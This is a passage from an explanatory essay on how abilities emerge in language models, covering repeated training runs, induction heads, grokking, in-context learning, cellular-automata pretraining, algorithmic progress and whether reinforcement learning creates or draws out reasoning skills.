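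In the addition task, the most common score jumped at a certain model size, while the average rose more smoothly. The share of runs scoring above 20% and the average score of those runs also rose gradually, except when the depth increased from two layers to three and a group of highly successful runs suddenly appeared. The researchers interpret this as the point where models reach the minimum capacity to learn the skill. In the counting task, one-layer models were nearly perfect at the sequence lengths used in training but never managed the longer ones, however wide the models were.

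A skill can have a real minimum model size, but the jump in performance on an ordinary chart may occur well above it. Between that minimum and the size at which most training runs succeed, some runs produce a model with the skill and others don't. The definition of emergence by Wei and colleagues doesn't allow for this.

All-or-nothing scoring doesn't explain the two clusters, because they remained when the researchers rescored the addition models on a continuous measure, the highest loss on any one token of the answer. The researchers chose the worst token because errors were rare and an average over the whole answer would have hidden them. That is reasonable for addition, where one wrong digit makes the answer wrong, but it also means that a model's average loss may reveal little about which cluster it is in.

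#### From toy tasks to language models

Training a large language model 80 times would cost too much, so the researchers approximated it. They took two models from the Qwen2.5 family, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, and replaced the last attention layer and the output layer with random values. They then continued training the whole model on a mix of news text and MMLU exam questions, and repeated this with 80 different sets of random values.

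When exam questions made up 5% of the mixture, most copies of the smaller model scored near zero on MMLU. At 10%, some copies remained near zero while others scored 25% or more. Above 20%, all of them scored around or above 25%, the score expected from guessing. The larger model consistently reached that level at 10%. The models also formed separate clusters by their loss on the exam, while their loss on the training text formed a single smooth cluster.

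A score near zero is far below what guessing would give, so the failed copies weren't producing valid answers. The copies differed mainly in whether they had learned the multiple-choice format, so the split is weak evidence of how much they knew about the 57 subjects. On a benchmark chart, a model that fails to learn the format can look as if it knows nothing.

In an experiment on English grammar, larger models applied a rule more consistently, but some applied the wrong one. The task was to turn statements into questions. "The dog that can't swim can bark" should become "Can the dog that can't swim bark?", which moves the main clause's auxiliary verb to the front. A model that moves the first auxiliary instead produces "Can't the dog that swim can bark?" The training questions fitted both rules. Most three-layer models scored around 70% on sentences where the two rules give different questions.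 With six layers, most runs scored 100%, but some scored 0% because they consistently moved the first auxiliary.

Repeated runs may also help explain why some scores fall with model size before they rise. In the counting task, average accuracy dipped and then recovered as the researchers widened the models. Accuracy in the successful runs kept improving with width, but fewer runs succeeded at intermediate widths. Some of the U-shaped curves in published benchmarks could have the same cause, though checking would require new training runs.

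### Attention patterns and induction heads

Researchers have looked inside the networks, especially at attention, to find out what separates a successful run from a failed one. Each layer of a Transformer contains several attention heads. As the model processes a token, each head gives a weight to that token and to every earlier one, and the weights add up to 1. The head then passes on a blend of information from those tokens in proportion to their weights.

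A head's attention pattern is the full set of these weights for a given text. Early in training the weights are nearly even, so with 50 tokens to attend to, each gets about 2%. Later, one head may put nearly all its weight on the previous token, and another on the previous occurrence of the current word.

*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022), by Olsson, Elhage and colleagues at Anthropic, describes the best-known example of a learned pattern. Suppose a story contains the unfamiliar name "Zorvak", which the model reads as the two tokens "Zor" and "vak". A head in one layer copies information about each token into the token after it, so "vak" carries a record that "Zor" came before it. When "Zor" appears again, a head in a later layer, called an induction head, uses that record to find "vak", puts its weight on it and raises the probability that "vak" comes next. The method works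 even on random tokens, whereas Google's translation model of 2007 could only look up word sequences it had stored.

Olsson and colleagues studied 34 Transformers and found that induction heads formed abruptly, after roughly 2.5 to 5 billion training tokens. During the same period, the models became much better at using earlier text. The researchers measured this by how much lower the loss was on the 500th token of a passage than on the 50th. This difference rose from under 0.15 to about 0.4, which means that the later token's average probability rose from at most 1.16 times to about 1.5 times that of the earlier one. The difference stayed near 0.4 for the rest of training, in models of many sizes.

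The change produced a visible bump in the overall loss, so it can't be an artefact of scoring against a pass mark. Its effects on individual words also fit the mechanism. In the opening paragraph of *Harry Potter*, the models got better at completing "Dursleys" once the name had already appeared, but worse at predicting the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed every earlier "Mrs".

An induction head needs another head in an earlier layer, and one-layer models never formed one or made the same gain. When the researchers altered the architecture so that a head could use information about the previous token directly, one-layer models made the gain too, and deeper models made it earlier. Removing the induction heads from small attention-only models eliminated nearly all the advantage from earlier text, which is strong causal evidence for those models. For the largest models, the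 researchers had no removal experiments and as few as 15 saved copies per run, so some other change at the same time might have produced both the heads and the gain.

The timing of this abrupt change can be calculated. *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (2025) gives a formula for it:

U = e^13.54 × B^−0.470 × C^−0.589

U is the number of updates to the parameters before induction heads appear, B is the number of passages in each update, and C is the context length, the number of tokens in a passage. With 16 passages of 64 tokens per update, the formula gives about 17,800 updates. With 512 passages of 1,024 tokens, it gives about 680. Doubling the context length cuts the number of updates by a third, but each update then covers twice as much text, so the total number of tokens rises by 33%. The formula accounts for about 97% of the variation in timing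 across repeated runs, but those runs had already finished, and forecasting new ones is a harder test.

Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) found a different effect of context length in a simplified Transformer with a minimal task. In *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, they report that the time before an induction head appeared grew with the square of the context length. Longer passages of ordinary text contain more repetitions to learn from, which may be why models trained on them needed fewer updates.

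### Moving a skill into an earlier copy of the model

The most direct recent evidence combines repeated training runs of the Pythia family of open models with a search for attention patterns. *PolyPythias* (2025) added 45 runs to the family, making ten seeds at each of five sizes from 14 to 410 million parameters. In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026), Baherwani, Chen and colleagues used these models to find out when particular skills appear.

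They gave each model a prompt with one correct next token. For example, a prompt might contain a string of digits followed by the same string without its last digit, which the model should supply. They counted a model as having the skill if it gave the correct token the highest probability at the end of training. The point of emergence is the first training step at which the correct token has the highest probability. They saved 154 copies of the model per run and estimated this point as the midpoint between the last copy that failed and the first that succeeded.

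Some of the smallest models never learned to complete the string, but all ten seeds did at 160 million and 410 million parameters. Larger models also learned it earlier on average, although the timing varied greatly between seeds. The researchers saw the same general trend on three other tasks: completing a word that had appeared earlier, continuing a numbered list, and working out that "Mary" should complete a sentence such as "Mary and John went out, and John gave the keys to".

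Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, found a related effect of size. They compared the probabilities that models trained with different seeds gave to each next token. During training, the models first became more alike and then diverged. Larger models later grew more alike again, but small ones never did. The models agreed more on common words than on rare ones, so they can agree well on average and still differ on an uncommon skill.

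In the experiments by Baherwani and colleagues, the probability of the right token also jumped, so the choice of pass mark can't explain the suddenness. But for most of training the saved copies are 1,000 steps apart, so a change that took several hundred steps would look instantaneous. Within one model, the answers to different prompts for the same task appeared at different times, so the score on a whole benchmark could still rise gradually.

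#### The transplant

To find out what had changed, the researchers took the first copy that had a skill and the copy saved just before it. They gave both the same prompt and recorded the attention patterns in the later copy. Then they forced one attention head in the earlier copy to use the later pattern, without changing any parameters, and measured how much the probability of the right answer rose. They tested the heads one at a time, then transplanted the patterns of the most influential heads together.

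Transplanting 16 heads into the earlier copy recovered most of the difference. Two of the transplanted attention patterns for the digit string were necessary. One put weight on the previous token and the other on the place to copy from, much as in an induction head.

This is good evidence that the earlier copy could already use the right information and lacked only the pattern to select it. It is weaker evidence for a general explanation of emergence. The researchers recorded the later pattern on the same prompt they tested, so it pointed the earlier copy towards that prompt's answer. They also chose the 16 heads for raising that answer's probability, and left out heads whose pattern had shifted towards the prompt's first token, although many of those were among the most influential. When they compared two digit-string prompts in the largest models, only about 6 of the 16 chosen heads were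 the same on average, compared with one or two expected by chance, so the models reused only some of the mechanism.

The experiment also doesn't explain why the pattern took so long to form. To investigate this, the researchers trained models on artificial tasks in which they knew the correct pattern.

#### Parity, context length and sparsity

In one task, a model reads 16 random bits and predicts 16 more. Each new bit is the parity of a fixed set of three of the original bits, meaning it is 1 if an odd number of those three are 1, and 0 otherwise. A model that has found only one or two of the three still can't do better than guess, because each missing bit is equally likely to flip the answer or leave it alone.

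The loss stayed flat for long periods and then dropped sharply, each time because the model had learned the rule for one output bit. At one drop the researchers examined, two attention heads had just gone from spreading their weight almost evenly to concentrating it on the correct bits. Models with different seeds learned the output bits in different orders and at different times.

The researchers then varied the number of input bits and the sparsity of the pattern, meaning the share of those bits that each output depends on. Patterns using about half the bits were the hardest, which fits the number of sets a model has to choose from:

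| Input bits | Possible sets containing half of them | What models learned in 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 70 | Every pattern |
| 16 | 12,870 | Sparse and dense patterns, with most difficulty near half |
| 32 | About 601 million | Almost nothing, unless each output used one bit or all of them |

Context length mattered even when the pattern was simple. In another task, each cell in a row changed according to its own value and those of its two neighbours. The initial plateau in training grew longer as the researchers lengthened the row, and with 512 cells no model made progress in 10,000 steps. When they added a bonus to the attention weights on the correct cells, the plateau lasted only about 100 steps at any row length. The number of possible rules had little effect on the plateau, so the main obstacle was learning which cells to attend to.

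Models with more attention heads did better on both artificial tasks. Baherwani and colleagues suggest that each head can learn a useful pattern independently, which gives larger models more chances to find one. This would help explain why larger Pythia models learned skills earlier, but the researchers didn't isolate the effect of the number of heads in Pythia.

### Progress before the score moves

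A skill that suddenly appears in a model's answers may have been developing inside it for a long time. An extreme case comes from *Grokking* (2022), in which Power, Burda and colleagues at OpenAI trained a Transformer of about 400,000 parameters on division in modular arithmetic. In this arithmetic, numbers wrap round as they do on a clock, here after 96. The researchers trained the model on half of all the possible problems and tested it on the other half.

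Within 1,000 steps the model got nearly all the training problems right, but it had only memorised them. On the half of the problems not used for training, it showed very little sign of improvement until step 100,000 and approached a perfect score only near step 1,000,000. The researchers call this delayed success on new problems "grokking".

The researchers had set up that run to emphasise how long the delay could be. It didn't use weight decay, which steadily shrinks the parameters and greatly helped on these tasks. The amount of data also mattered. On a different task, when the training set contained 25% to 30% of the possible problems, reducing that share by one percentage point increased the typical time to success by 40% to 50%. With larger training sets, scores on old and new problems tended to rise together.

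Grokking therefore differs from the jumps in Pythia. In grokking, the model improves on new problems late, after the training loss has already become very low, while Baherwani and colleagues describe sudden drops in the training loss itself. The training also differs, since grokking occurs when a model goes over a small dataset many times, whereas language models see most of their training text only once or a few times.

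#### The procedure behind one delayed jump

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out what a one-layer Transformer had learned when it grokked addition with numbers that wrap round to 0 after 112. The network represented each number as an angle on a circle and used the trigonometric formulas for adding angles. Addition on a clock face works the same way, with 12 positions instead of 113. On a clock, 9 is a turn of 270 degrees and 5 is a turn of 150. Together they make 420 degrees, a full turn plus 60, which gives 2.

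The network used five circles, on which consecutive numbers were 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52 positions apart. On any one circle some wrong answers lie close to the right one, but only the right answer fits well on all five. When the researchers blocked the signals for these circles, the loss rose to 5.27, worse than the 4.73 that a model would get by giving every answer equal probability. So the network was using this trigonometric procedure, which no engineer had written into it. It is one of the clearest known cases of an undesigned method, and it has one of the signs of emergence that Krakauer and colleagues look for, a compressed internal representation that the system uses.

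Because Nanda and colleagues knew the method, they could measure it during training. They calculated the loss using only the five circles, and the loss on the training problems with the circles removed. An epoch in the table below is one pass through the training set.

| Epochs | What happened inside | Accuracy on new sums |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1,400 | The network memorised the training sums and made no use of the circles | Low |
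| 1,400 to 9,400 | The circle method formed, and answers to the training sums came to depend on it | Low |
| 9,400 to 14,000 | Weight decay removed the memorised answers | Rose sharply to nearly 100% |

The method had formed well before the score moved. Accuracy jumped only when the memorised answers stopped interfering with it.

#### Progress in learning parity

A model can also make hidden progress without memorising anything. In *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022) trained many kinds of network on a stream of new parity problems. Most of the networks showed no improvement for a long time and then solved the task quickly.

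In a million attempts, no run succeeded almost immediately, though a few should have if training were a random search that eventually got lucky. Runs that started from the same parameters finished at similar times even when they received different data, so for this task the starting parameters accounted for most of the difference between seeds.

The researchers found that training steadily strengthened the weights on the relevant bits. They could track this exactly in a simplified network that multiplies several sums together, each containing one relevant bit. The weight on each relevant bit grows at a rate equal to the product of the other relevant weights. With three relevant bits and equal weights w, each weight grows at a rate of w², so it takes half a unit of time to go from 1 to 2, a quarter from 2 to 4 and an eighth from 4 to 8. Until these weights are large, the irrelevant bits together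 affect the output more than the relevant ones, and the answers are little better than guesses. On large problems, the error rate stays at or above 49% for nearly all of training.

These results show that a model's score, or even its loss, can jump without everything measurable jumping too. They are less useful for forecasting. Nanda and colleagues could define their measures only after studying the finished network and identifying its five circles, and they say they had no general way to predict when the jump would come. Barak and colleagues had a more practical measure, the largest change in any weight since the start of training, which doesn't require knowing the answer. But they tested it on parity problems, and a language model learns many things at once, any of which could change its weights.

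### What small models leave open

Researchers have repeated training runs only on models far smaller than those at the frontier. PaLM, from 2022, has over 1,300 times as many parameters as the largest Pythia model in these experiments. The Qwen runs used somewhat larger models, but all copies of a model started with the same trained lower layers, so these runs can't show how much complete training runs would differ.

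These results don't settle how much the random seed matters for frontier models. Models trained from all ten seeds learned the digit-string task at 160 million parameters, so the seed may matter little for any skill once a model is well above the minimum size for it. But developers care most about the hardest tasks their newest model can just manage, and the seed may matter most for those. Testing this would require training a frontier model several times, and developers have good reason to spend that money on a better model instead.

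The skills in these studies are also simple. Baherwani and colleagues call their Pythia tasks elementary, and note that attention patterns that depend on a text's content may behave differently from the fixed-position patterns in their artificial tasks. A new mathematical proof requires thousands of tokens, extensive knowledge and many separate skills. Missing attention patterns might delay some of those skills, but nobody has shown that they are the main obstacle. Post-training is a further complication, because a company may train directly for a skill that the pretrained model lacks.

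One failed run is poor evidence that models of its size can't learn a skill, and a jump between two models that were each trained once may be partly luck. The loss threshold that Du and colleagues reported is also uncertain, because each of their three long runs used one seed. But those runs agreed closely, which suggests that luck had only a modest effect on such broad tests. Repeating the runs with new seeds would show whether the threshold stays at 2.2.

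## Experiments that vary the data or the design

When a company releases a better model, it has usually changed the data, the architecture and the training methods together, which makes their effects hard to separate. OpenAI's loss series has this problem. With smaller models, researchers can change one factor and hold the others fixed.

### Learning from examples in the prompt

Language models can often learn an unfamiliar task from a few examples in the prompt, without any change to their parameters. Researchers call this in-context learning, and induction heads are one mechanism behind it. GPT-3 acquired this ability from ordinary text, but engineers had earlier built networks to have it. They reassigned the labels in every training sequence, so a network could find the right answer only by using the examples in that sequence.

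In *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers* (2022), Chan, Santoro and colleagues investigated which features of ordinary text produce in-context learning. They trained a 12-layer Transformer on Omniglot, a collection of 1,623 handwritten characters from many alphabets. Each training sequence had eight images, each followed by a numerical label, and then a ninth image for the model to label. Every character kept the same label throughout training, so a model could do well by memorising the labels. In "bursty" sequences, the ninth character also appeared three times among the first eight, so a model could instead copy the label from earlier in the sequence.

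To test the model, the researchers took two characters it had never seen, randomly labelled one 0 and the other 1, and showed it four examples of each before the image it had to label. Memorised labels don't help in this test, and guessing scores 50%.

Models did better on this test when more of their training sequences were bursty, and when the researchers raised the number of different characters from 100 to 1,600, which made each one rarer. Neither feature was enough alone. Ordinary text has both, since a rare name such as "Dursley" recurs many times in one book. A model can therefore predict the name better by looking back at earlier text than by memorising how often it occurs.

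Other changes that made memorising harder also strengthened in-context learning. One was to vary a character's label from one sequence to another, and the other was to show each character in 20 people's handwriting instead of as one fixed image.

Most of the models either learned from examples or remembered labels, but didn't do both. Large language models do both, and Chan's group's results suggest this may be because some words are much more common than others. The group made the probability of each character proportional to 1/r^α, where r is its rank in frequency. With α at 0, all characters are equally common. With α at 1 and 12,800 characters (the originals plus rotated and mirrored copies), the most common character makes up about 10% of the data and the top ten about 29%. Models trained at this setting memorised the ten most common characters and could still learn new ones from examples.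 With α at 3, three characters made up 97% of the data and the models lost in-context learning. English words follow this formula with α close to 1, though the researchers caution that the best value may differ under other training conditions.

The researchers then kept the data and replaced the Transformer with recurrent networks, including the LSTM, the standard design for text before 2017. A recurrent network reads one item at a time and carries forward a fixed-size summary. These networks had the same number of layers and parameters as the Transformer, and the researchers tried many training settings, but none of the networks scored above chance.

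This ability needed both the right data and the right architecture. The composition of the data mattered here, rather than the amount, as is popularly claimed. The experiment tested only small networks that label images, so a larger recurrent network trained on text might do better.

### Training on cellular automata

Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2024), in *Intelligence at the Edge of Chaos*, went further and trained models on data with no human source at all. They used elementary cellular automata, which are rows of cells that each hold a 0 or a 1. At every step, each cell takes a new value that depends only on its current value and those of its two neighbours. Three cells can be in eight states, and a rule lists the new value for each state. This is the whole of Rule 110:

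| Left, centre and right cells | 111 | 110 | 101 | 100 | 011 | 010 | 001 | 000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New value of the centre cell | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The bottom row is the number 110 in binary. Under this rule, and with zeros beyond the edges, 000100 becomes 001100, then 011100, then 110100. There are 256 such rules, or 88 if mirror images and similar duplicates count once. The physicist Stephen Wolfram sorted them into four classes: those that soon become uniform, those that repeat, those that look chaotic, and those that, like Rule 110, produce irregular structures against an orderly background. Rule 110 can in principle carry out any computation.

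"Complexity" in this study mostly means Lempel-Ziv complexity, which counts the different substrings in the automaton's output. Complex patterns are therefore hard to compress. A row that stays all zeros scores very low, while pure noise, such as a record of coin flips, would score near the top, because the measure doesn't depend on whether a pattern is useful or meaningful. It also doesn't describe the rule itself, since every rule is a list of eight values.

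The researchers trained a separate copy of GPT-2 on each rule to predict the automaton's later rows. They then froze the inner layers and trained only the input and output layers on new tasks. In the easy reasoning task, a model had to continue a sequence of squares that changed colour in a fixed order. In the hard reasoning task, shapes changed colour, rotated and moved at the same time. The other tasks were predicting the next move in strong players' chess games and choosing the best move in Nim, a game of removing objects from heaps. The models had the same design, so differences in their results should come mainly from the automaton.

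| Task | What the researchers measured | Correlation with complexity | Share of the variation it accounts for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy reasoning | Speed of reaching 80% accuracy | 0.73 | 54% |
| Nim | Speed of reaching 20% accuracy | 0.63 | 40% |
| Chess | Final accuracy | 0.44 | 19% |
| Hard reasoning | Speed of reaching 80% accuracy | 0.39 | 15% |

The last column is the square of the correlation. Complexity accounts for about half of the differences between models on the easiest task and much less on the hard reasoning task and chess.

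As a control, the researchers shuffled the rows in time, so each row was as complex as before but no longer followed from the one above it. Models trained on the shuffled rows learned the easy task much more slowly. The benefit therefore depended on a process that the model could discover, not just on the complexity of each row.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that there is a "sweet spot" between order and chaos. Some chaotic rules, such as 105, 146 and 150, led to poor results on hard reasoning and chess. But the evidence for a peak comes largely from a few such rules, and a positive correlation alone can't establish a peak. In the reasoning tasks, chaotic rules still did better on average than uniform and repeating ones.

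They also noticed that models trained on complex rules paid more attention to earlier rows, although the current row is enough to work out the next. They conjecture that these models had learned a richer method than the rule itself, and that this method carried over to new tasks. They also conjecture that creating intelligence may require only exposure to complexity. The results don't support so broad a claim. People designed the reasoning tasks and played the chess games, and nearly all the models mastered the reasoning tasks with enough further training, so the automaton mainly affected how quickly they learned.

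#### Automata before ordinary text

In *Training Language Models via Neural Cellular Automata*, Lee, Han and colleagues (2026) tested whether this kind of data helps ordinary language models. Their automata ran on a 12-by-12 grid in which each cell had ten possible states, and a small neural network with random parameters supplied each rule. Because every sequence came from a different rule, a model had to infer the rule from the sequence, much as it does during in-context learning. The researchers discarded sequences that a standard compression program could shrink to half their size or less.

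They trained models first on 164 million tokens of this output and then on billions of tokens of ordinary text, mathematics or code. In the main comparisons, with models of 1.6 and 3 billion parameters, the final perplexity was 4% to 6% lower than without the automata. A 6% cut in perplexity lowers the loss by about 0.06. The models also reached the ordinary model's final loss with 1.3 to 1.6 times fewer tokens.

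Training first on the automata even worked better than training first on 1.6 billion tokens of ordinary text. Both models were later trained on a large amount of ordinary text, so the extra text at the start added little that the later training didn't provide. The comparison is good evidence that models learn something from automata that they learn slowly from text, but it doesn't show that automata could replace text.

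The benefit was small on tests of reasoning. Given 32 attempts per problem, the share of GSM8K word problems solved rose from 36.6% to 37.9%, and an improvement on one coding test was not statistically significant. Most of the transferable benefit was in the attention layers. This fits the Pythia experiments, where missing attention patterns delayed simple skills. Simpler automata helped more with code, while more complex ones helped more with mathematics and web text. *Procedural Pretraining* (2026) similarly found that different kinds of artificial data improve different algorithmic skills, and that the benefits persist after fine-tuning.

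Krakauer and colleagues describe language models as systems that absorb structure from human knowledge. The automata experiments suggest that part of what a model learns in training is more general, such as how to track and apply a pattern, and that simple programs can supply it. Automata can't supply knowledge of particular things, such as French, so that has to come from other data. The small version of PaLM lost over half its translation score when researchers removed the translations from its data.

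### How much progress came from design

Engineers have also greatly improved the design of models. Ho and colleagues (2024) estimated, in a widely cited result, that a developer using the methods of 2023 would need only 1/22,000 of the compute required by the methods of 2012 to train a language model to the same performance.

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, investigated which changes account for this. They took a small modern Transformer, swapped its components one at a time for older ones, and measured how much more compute the model needed to reach the same loss. Most of the components they tested, including the optimiser and the way the model encodes the position of each word, had each improved efficiency less than twofold. The improvements also overlapped. Multiplying the separate gains, including the one from replacing the LSTM,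 gives a predicted 21.7-fold improvement, but making all the changes together gave a 7.9-fold improvement.

That leaves most of the 22,000 unexplained. The researchers explained a large part of it by comparing LSTMs with Transformers at several scales. The Transformer was 7.9 times as efficient at a high loss, which takes little compute to reach, and 29 times as efficient at a lower loss. They estimated that the factor reached about 77 at 2017 compute levels.

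The advantage grows because the two loss curves have different slopes. Suppose that the avoidable part of the loss falls in proportion to C^(−α) for the LSTM and C^(−β) for the Transformer, where C is compute and β is larger than α. The Transformer's advantage in compute is then proportional to

C^(1 − α/β)

If α/β were 0.8, the advantage would quadruple with every thousandfold increase in compute. A design change that does not alter the slope gives an advantage of the same factor at every scale, and the researchers found that the changes made to the Transformer after 2017 were of this kind.

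Their measurements, extended to the compute levels of 2023, account for a total gain of 3,360 times over the LSTM. The move to the Transformer contributes a factor of 352, Chinchilla's better balance between parameters and data contributes 3.7, and everything else contributes about 2.6. Because these gains multiply, it is natural to compare them on a logarithmic scale, where the first two make up 88% of the total.

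The factor of 352 is the least certain number in the calculation, because the largest Transformer in the experiments had only 29 million parameters and nobody has trained a plain LSTM at the scale of 2023 to check it. Even so, the slopes differed clearly within the range tested, and other researchers had found a similar difference in speech models. The Chinchilla figure assumes that developers had followed the earlier advice on model size. Gundlach and colleagues also left out better tokenizers and data selection because the estimates were too uncertain.

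Nobody can therefore give a single percentage for how much progress came from design, because the gains from the same ten years of new methods look modest on a small compute budget and enormous on a large one. Koehn and Knowles had seen something similar when they compared neural and statistical translation. Since the compute behind notable models grew about fourfold a year, some of what looked like a steady series of better ideas may have been one good idea whose benefit grew with compute.

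*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) argues that if better algorithms help only to the extent that there is enough compute to exploit them, a sudden leap in algorithms would not bring an equally sudden leap in capability. The paper presents the bias toward large scales as conclusively established, but Gundlach's small models alone cannot support that conclusion.

### Whether post-training adds abilities or draws them out

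Lu and colleagues (2024) argued that many of the abilities in the 2022 surveys amount to in-context learning. According to *Neither Stochastic Parroting nor AGI* (2025), they ran 1,000 experiments and found a large overlap between the tasks that models can do with examples in the prompt and the tasks that instruction-tuned models can do without them. They infer that instruction tuning, a form of post-training, lets a model use in-context learning without examples, and that the apparent new abilities arrive when in-context learning becomes powerful enough.

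This theory predicts the overlap, but the overlap would also appear if some tasks were easier than others for every kind of model. Even if Lu and colleagues are right, they have explained many undesigned abilities in terms of in-context learning, which nobody designed into GPT-3 either.

#### Reinforcement learning and many attempts

The effect of reinforcement learning, the method behind reasoning models, is more actively disputed. The model attempts a problem many times, a program checks the answers, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. This greatly improves scores in mathematics and programming. Researchers disagree about whether the model has learned to do something new or has become more reliable at something it could already do occasionally.

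Researchers usually test this with pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If a model has a probability p of solving a problem on each attempt, its chance of solving it within k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^k. In this invented example, a model faces ten problems before and after reinforcement learning:

| Model (invented) | Success rate per attempt | Pass@1 | Pass@128 | Pass@1,024 |
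|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 1% on all ten problems | 1% | 72% | 100% |
| After | 60% on seven, 0% on three | 42% | 70% | 70% |

Training has made this model far more useful, but it can now solve fewer of the problems.

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) found this pattern in real models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. With one attempt per problem, the models trained by reinforcement learning solved more problems than the original models. With tens or hundreds of attempts, the original models caught up and then solved more on every mathematics benchmark tested. On one of these, Minerva, a 32-billion-parameter model solved about 9% more problems in 128 attempts before reinforcement learning than after it.

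A model given hundreds of attempts may reach the right number by bad reasoning, so the researchers read the solutions to the hardest GSM8K problems that the original model had solved. For 24 of the 25 problems, at least one solution was sound. For the trained model, the figure was 23 of 25. By contrast, distilled models, which are trained on solutions written by a stronger model, could solve problems that they could not solve before.

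This is strong evidence that the training methods Yue and colleagues examined mostly drew out existing abilities. Yue and colleagues don't claim that reinforcement learning can only do this, and they suggest that larger training runs and tasks with many rounds of interaction might produce new ones.

#### Combining known skills

The best evidence on the other side comes from artificial tasks, where researchers know what a model had learned before the experiment. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, taught a model functions that change a string of letters. For example, f might reverse a string and g might double each letter, so applying f and then g turns "ab" into "bbaa". After reinforcement learning on combined functions, the model could handle combinations it had not seen, including ones longer than those in training. It could also combine skills in a different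 task where it had learned only the separate skills. Next-token training on the same data produced none of these abilities.

Other experiments were less encouraging. *Select and Improve* (2026) used chains of algebra problems in which each answer feeds into the next. If a model had first trained on worked examples of two-part chains, reinforcement learning extended the skill to chains of three to five parts. Without those examples, reinforcement learning brought no improvement, even though the model could solve each part separately. The paper notes that this conflicts with Yuan's result. In *OMEGA* (2025), models trained by reinforcement learning on separate mathematical skills often scored above 69% on them, but usually failed when a problem required two skills together. Their scores stayed near zero on most problems that required a new strategy.

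*Composition-RL* (2026) joined existing mathematics problems in pairs and trained models on the pairs. On chains of three problems, a 4-billion-parameter model trained this way scored 69%, against 40% for one trained on the problems separately. For a 30-billion-parameter model, the scores were 78% and 58%. Models therefore seem able to learn to combine skills if the training requires it.

*KARL* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning gave new abilities to an agent, a model that works through a task over many steps. The trained agent solved some training problems that the original model had failed in all 16 attempts. This is weak evidence on its own, because a model with a 1% success rate would fail all 16 attempts 85% of the time. The trained agent also outperformed the original model at every number of attempts tested, which is better evidence. In Yue's experiments, the original models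 eventually overtook the trained ones as the number of attempts increased.

#### A range in which new ability appears

Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, explain much of this conflict with an experiment that controls all the training data. They pretrained models of 100 million parameters on arithmetic word problems that took 2 to 10 operations to solve, then trained them with reinforcement learning on problems of different lengths. An answer counted as correct only if every step was right, which excluded lucky guesses.

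On problems of 2 to 10 operations, training improved pass@1 but never pass@128, as Yue and colleagues had found. Training on problems of 11 to 14 operations, which the model could solve occasionally, raised pass@128 by up to 42 points on those problems and on still longer ones. The paper calls the range from 11 to 14 operations the model's "edge of competence". Training on much easier or much harder problems brought no comparable gain.

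In a related experiment, reinforcement learning extended the model's skill to a different kind of story only when pretraining had included enough of those stories. It failed when they made up 0.1% of the pretraining data or less and succeeded when they made up 1%, even on problems with 20 operations.

The limit exists because a model that never succeeds never gets a reward, so training has nothing to reinforce. In 16 attempts at a problem, a model that succeeds one time in five has a 97% chance of at least one reward, while a model that succeeds once in 100,000 attempts has a 0.016% chance. Qu (2026), in *Primitives and Paths*, confirmed the effect in three small language models. Some had mastered every step of a task but had never completed the whole, and reinforcement learning failed to improve them. A modest number of worked examples was enough to get the training started.

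The effect of reinforcement learning also depends on the training that comes before it. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) applied reinforcement learning directly to partly pretrained models, which then solved more GSM8K math problems both on a single attempt and when allowed 32 attempts. When the researchers first fine-tuned the same models on worked solutions, reinforcement learning improved only the single-attempt score.

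Reinforcement learning can add abilities, but the evidence so far is for abilities close to what the model can already do. Part of the remaining dispute is about definitions. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) calls a change "elicitation" if it only makes accessible behaviour more reliable, and "accessible" has to mean within some number of attempts. A solution that a model would find once in a billion attempts is in a sense already there, but it has no practical use. Training can also extend the range of problems a model is able to learn. Once it has mastered problems of 14 operations, slightly longer ones come within reach. Repeating this might take the model far beyond its original abilities, but the controlled experiments are too small to show how far.

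Abilities from reinforcement learning are more designed than those from pretraining. Engineers choose the problems and write the tests that check the answers, though they still don't write the solutions. This may be the best description of OpenAI's reasoning models, which improved greatly while the company's pretraining loss hardly changed.

### Whether scale is enough

In *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), Rich Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, argued against building human ideas about thinking into machines. According to the news article *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*, published by Transformer, his lesson is that general, brute-force computation usually works better than trying to recreate our own thinking.

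Chan's recurrent networks are a clear counterexample to the idea, sometimes drawn from Sutton's argument, that design doesn't matter. His actual argument fits the evidence better, because the Transformer is a general method that makes good use of additional compute rather than a theory of grammar or human reasoning. By Gundlach's figures, it produced a larger gain than all the other changes combined.

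The best-known criticism of language models is in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021), by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and colleagues. They described a language model as a system that stitches together pieces of language it has seen, according to how likely they are to go together, without any reference to meaning. Experiments bear differently on the claim about recombining old material and the claim about meaning.

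The claim about recombination is too strong as a general description. Chan's models labelled characters that were absent from their training data, and the network that Nanda and colleagues studied added numbers by a trigonometric method. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li and colleagues (2022) trained OthelloGPT only on games that began with three of the four possible opening moves. In games that began with the fourth, almost all of the network's moves were still legal.

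The researchers also trained small networks, called probes, to read the state of each square on the board from OthelloGPT's internal signals. They then altered those signals to flip the colour of one disc in the network's internal representation of the board. OthelloGPT's predictions changed to moves that were legal on the altered board. That would be very unlikely if the network didn't use this representation to choose moves, so the evidence that it does is stronger than Krakauer and colleagues acknowledge. The experiment doesn't resolve their other doubt, because a network could still work out the board from a large collection of special cases.

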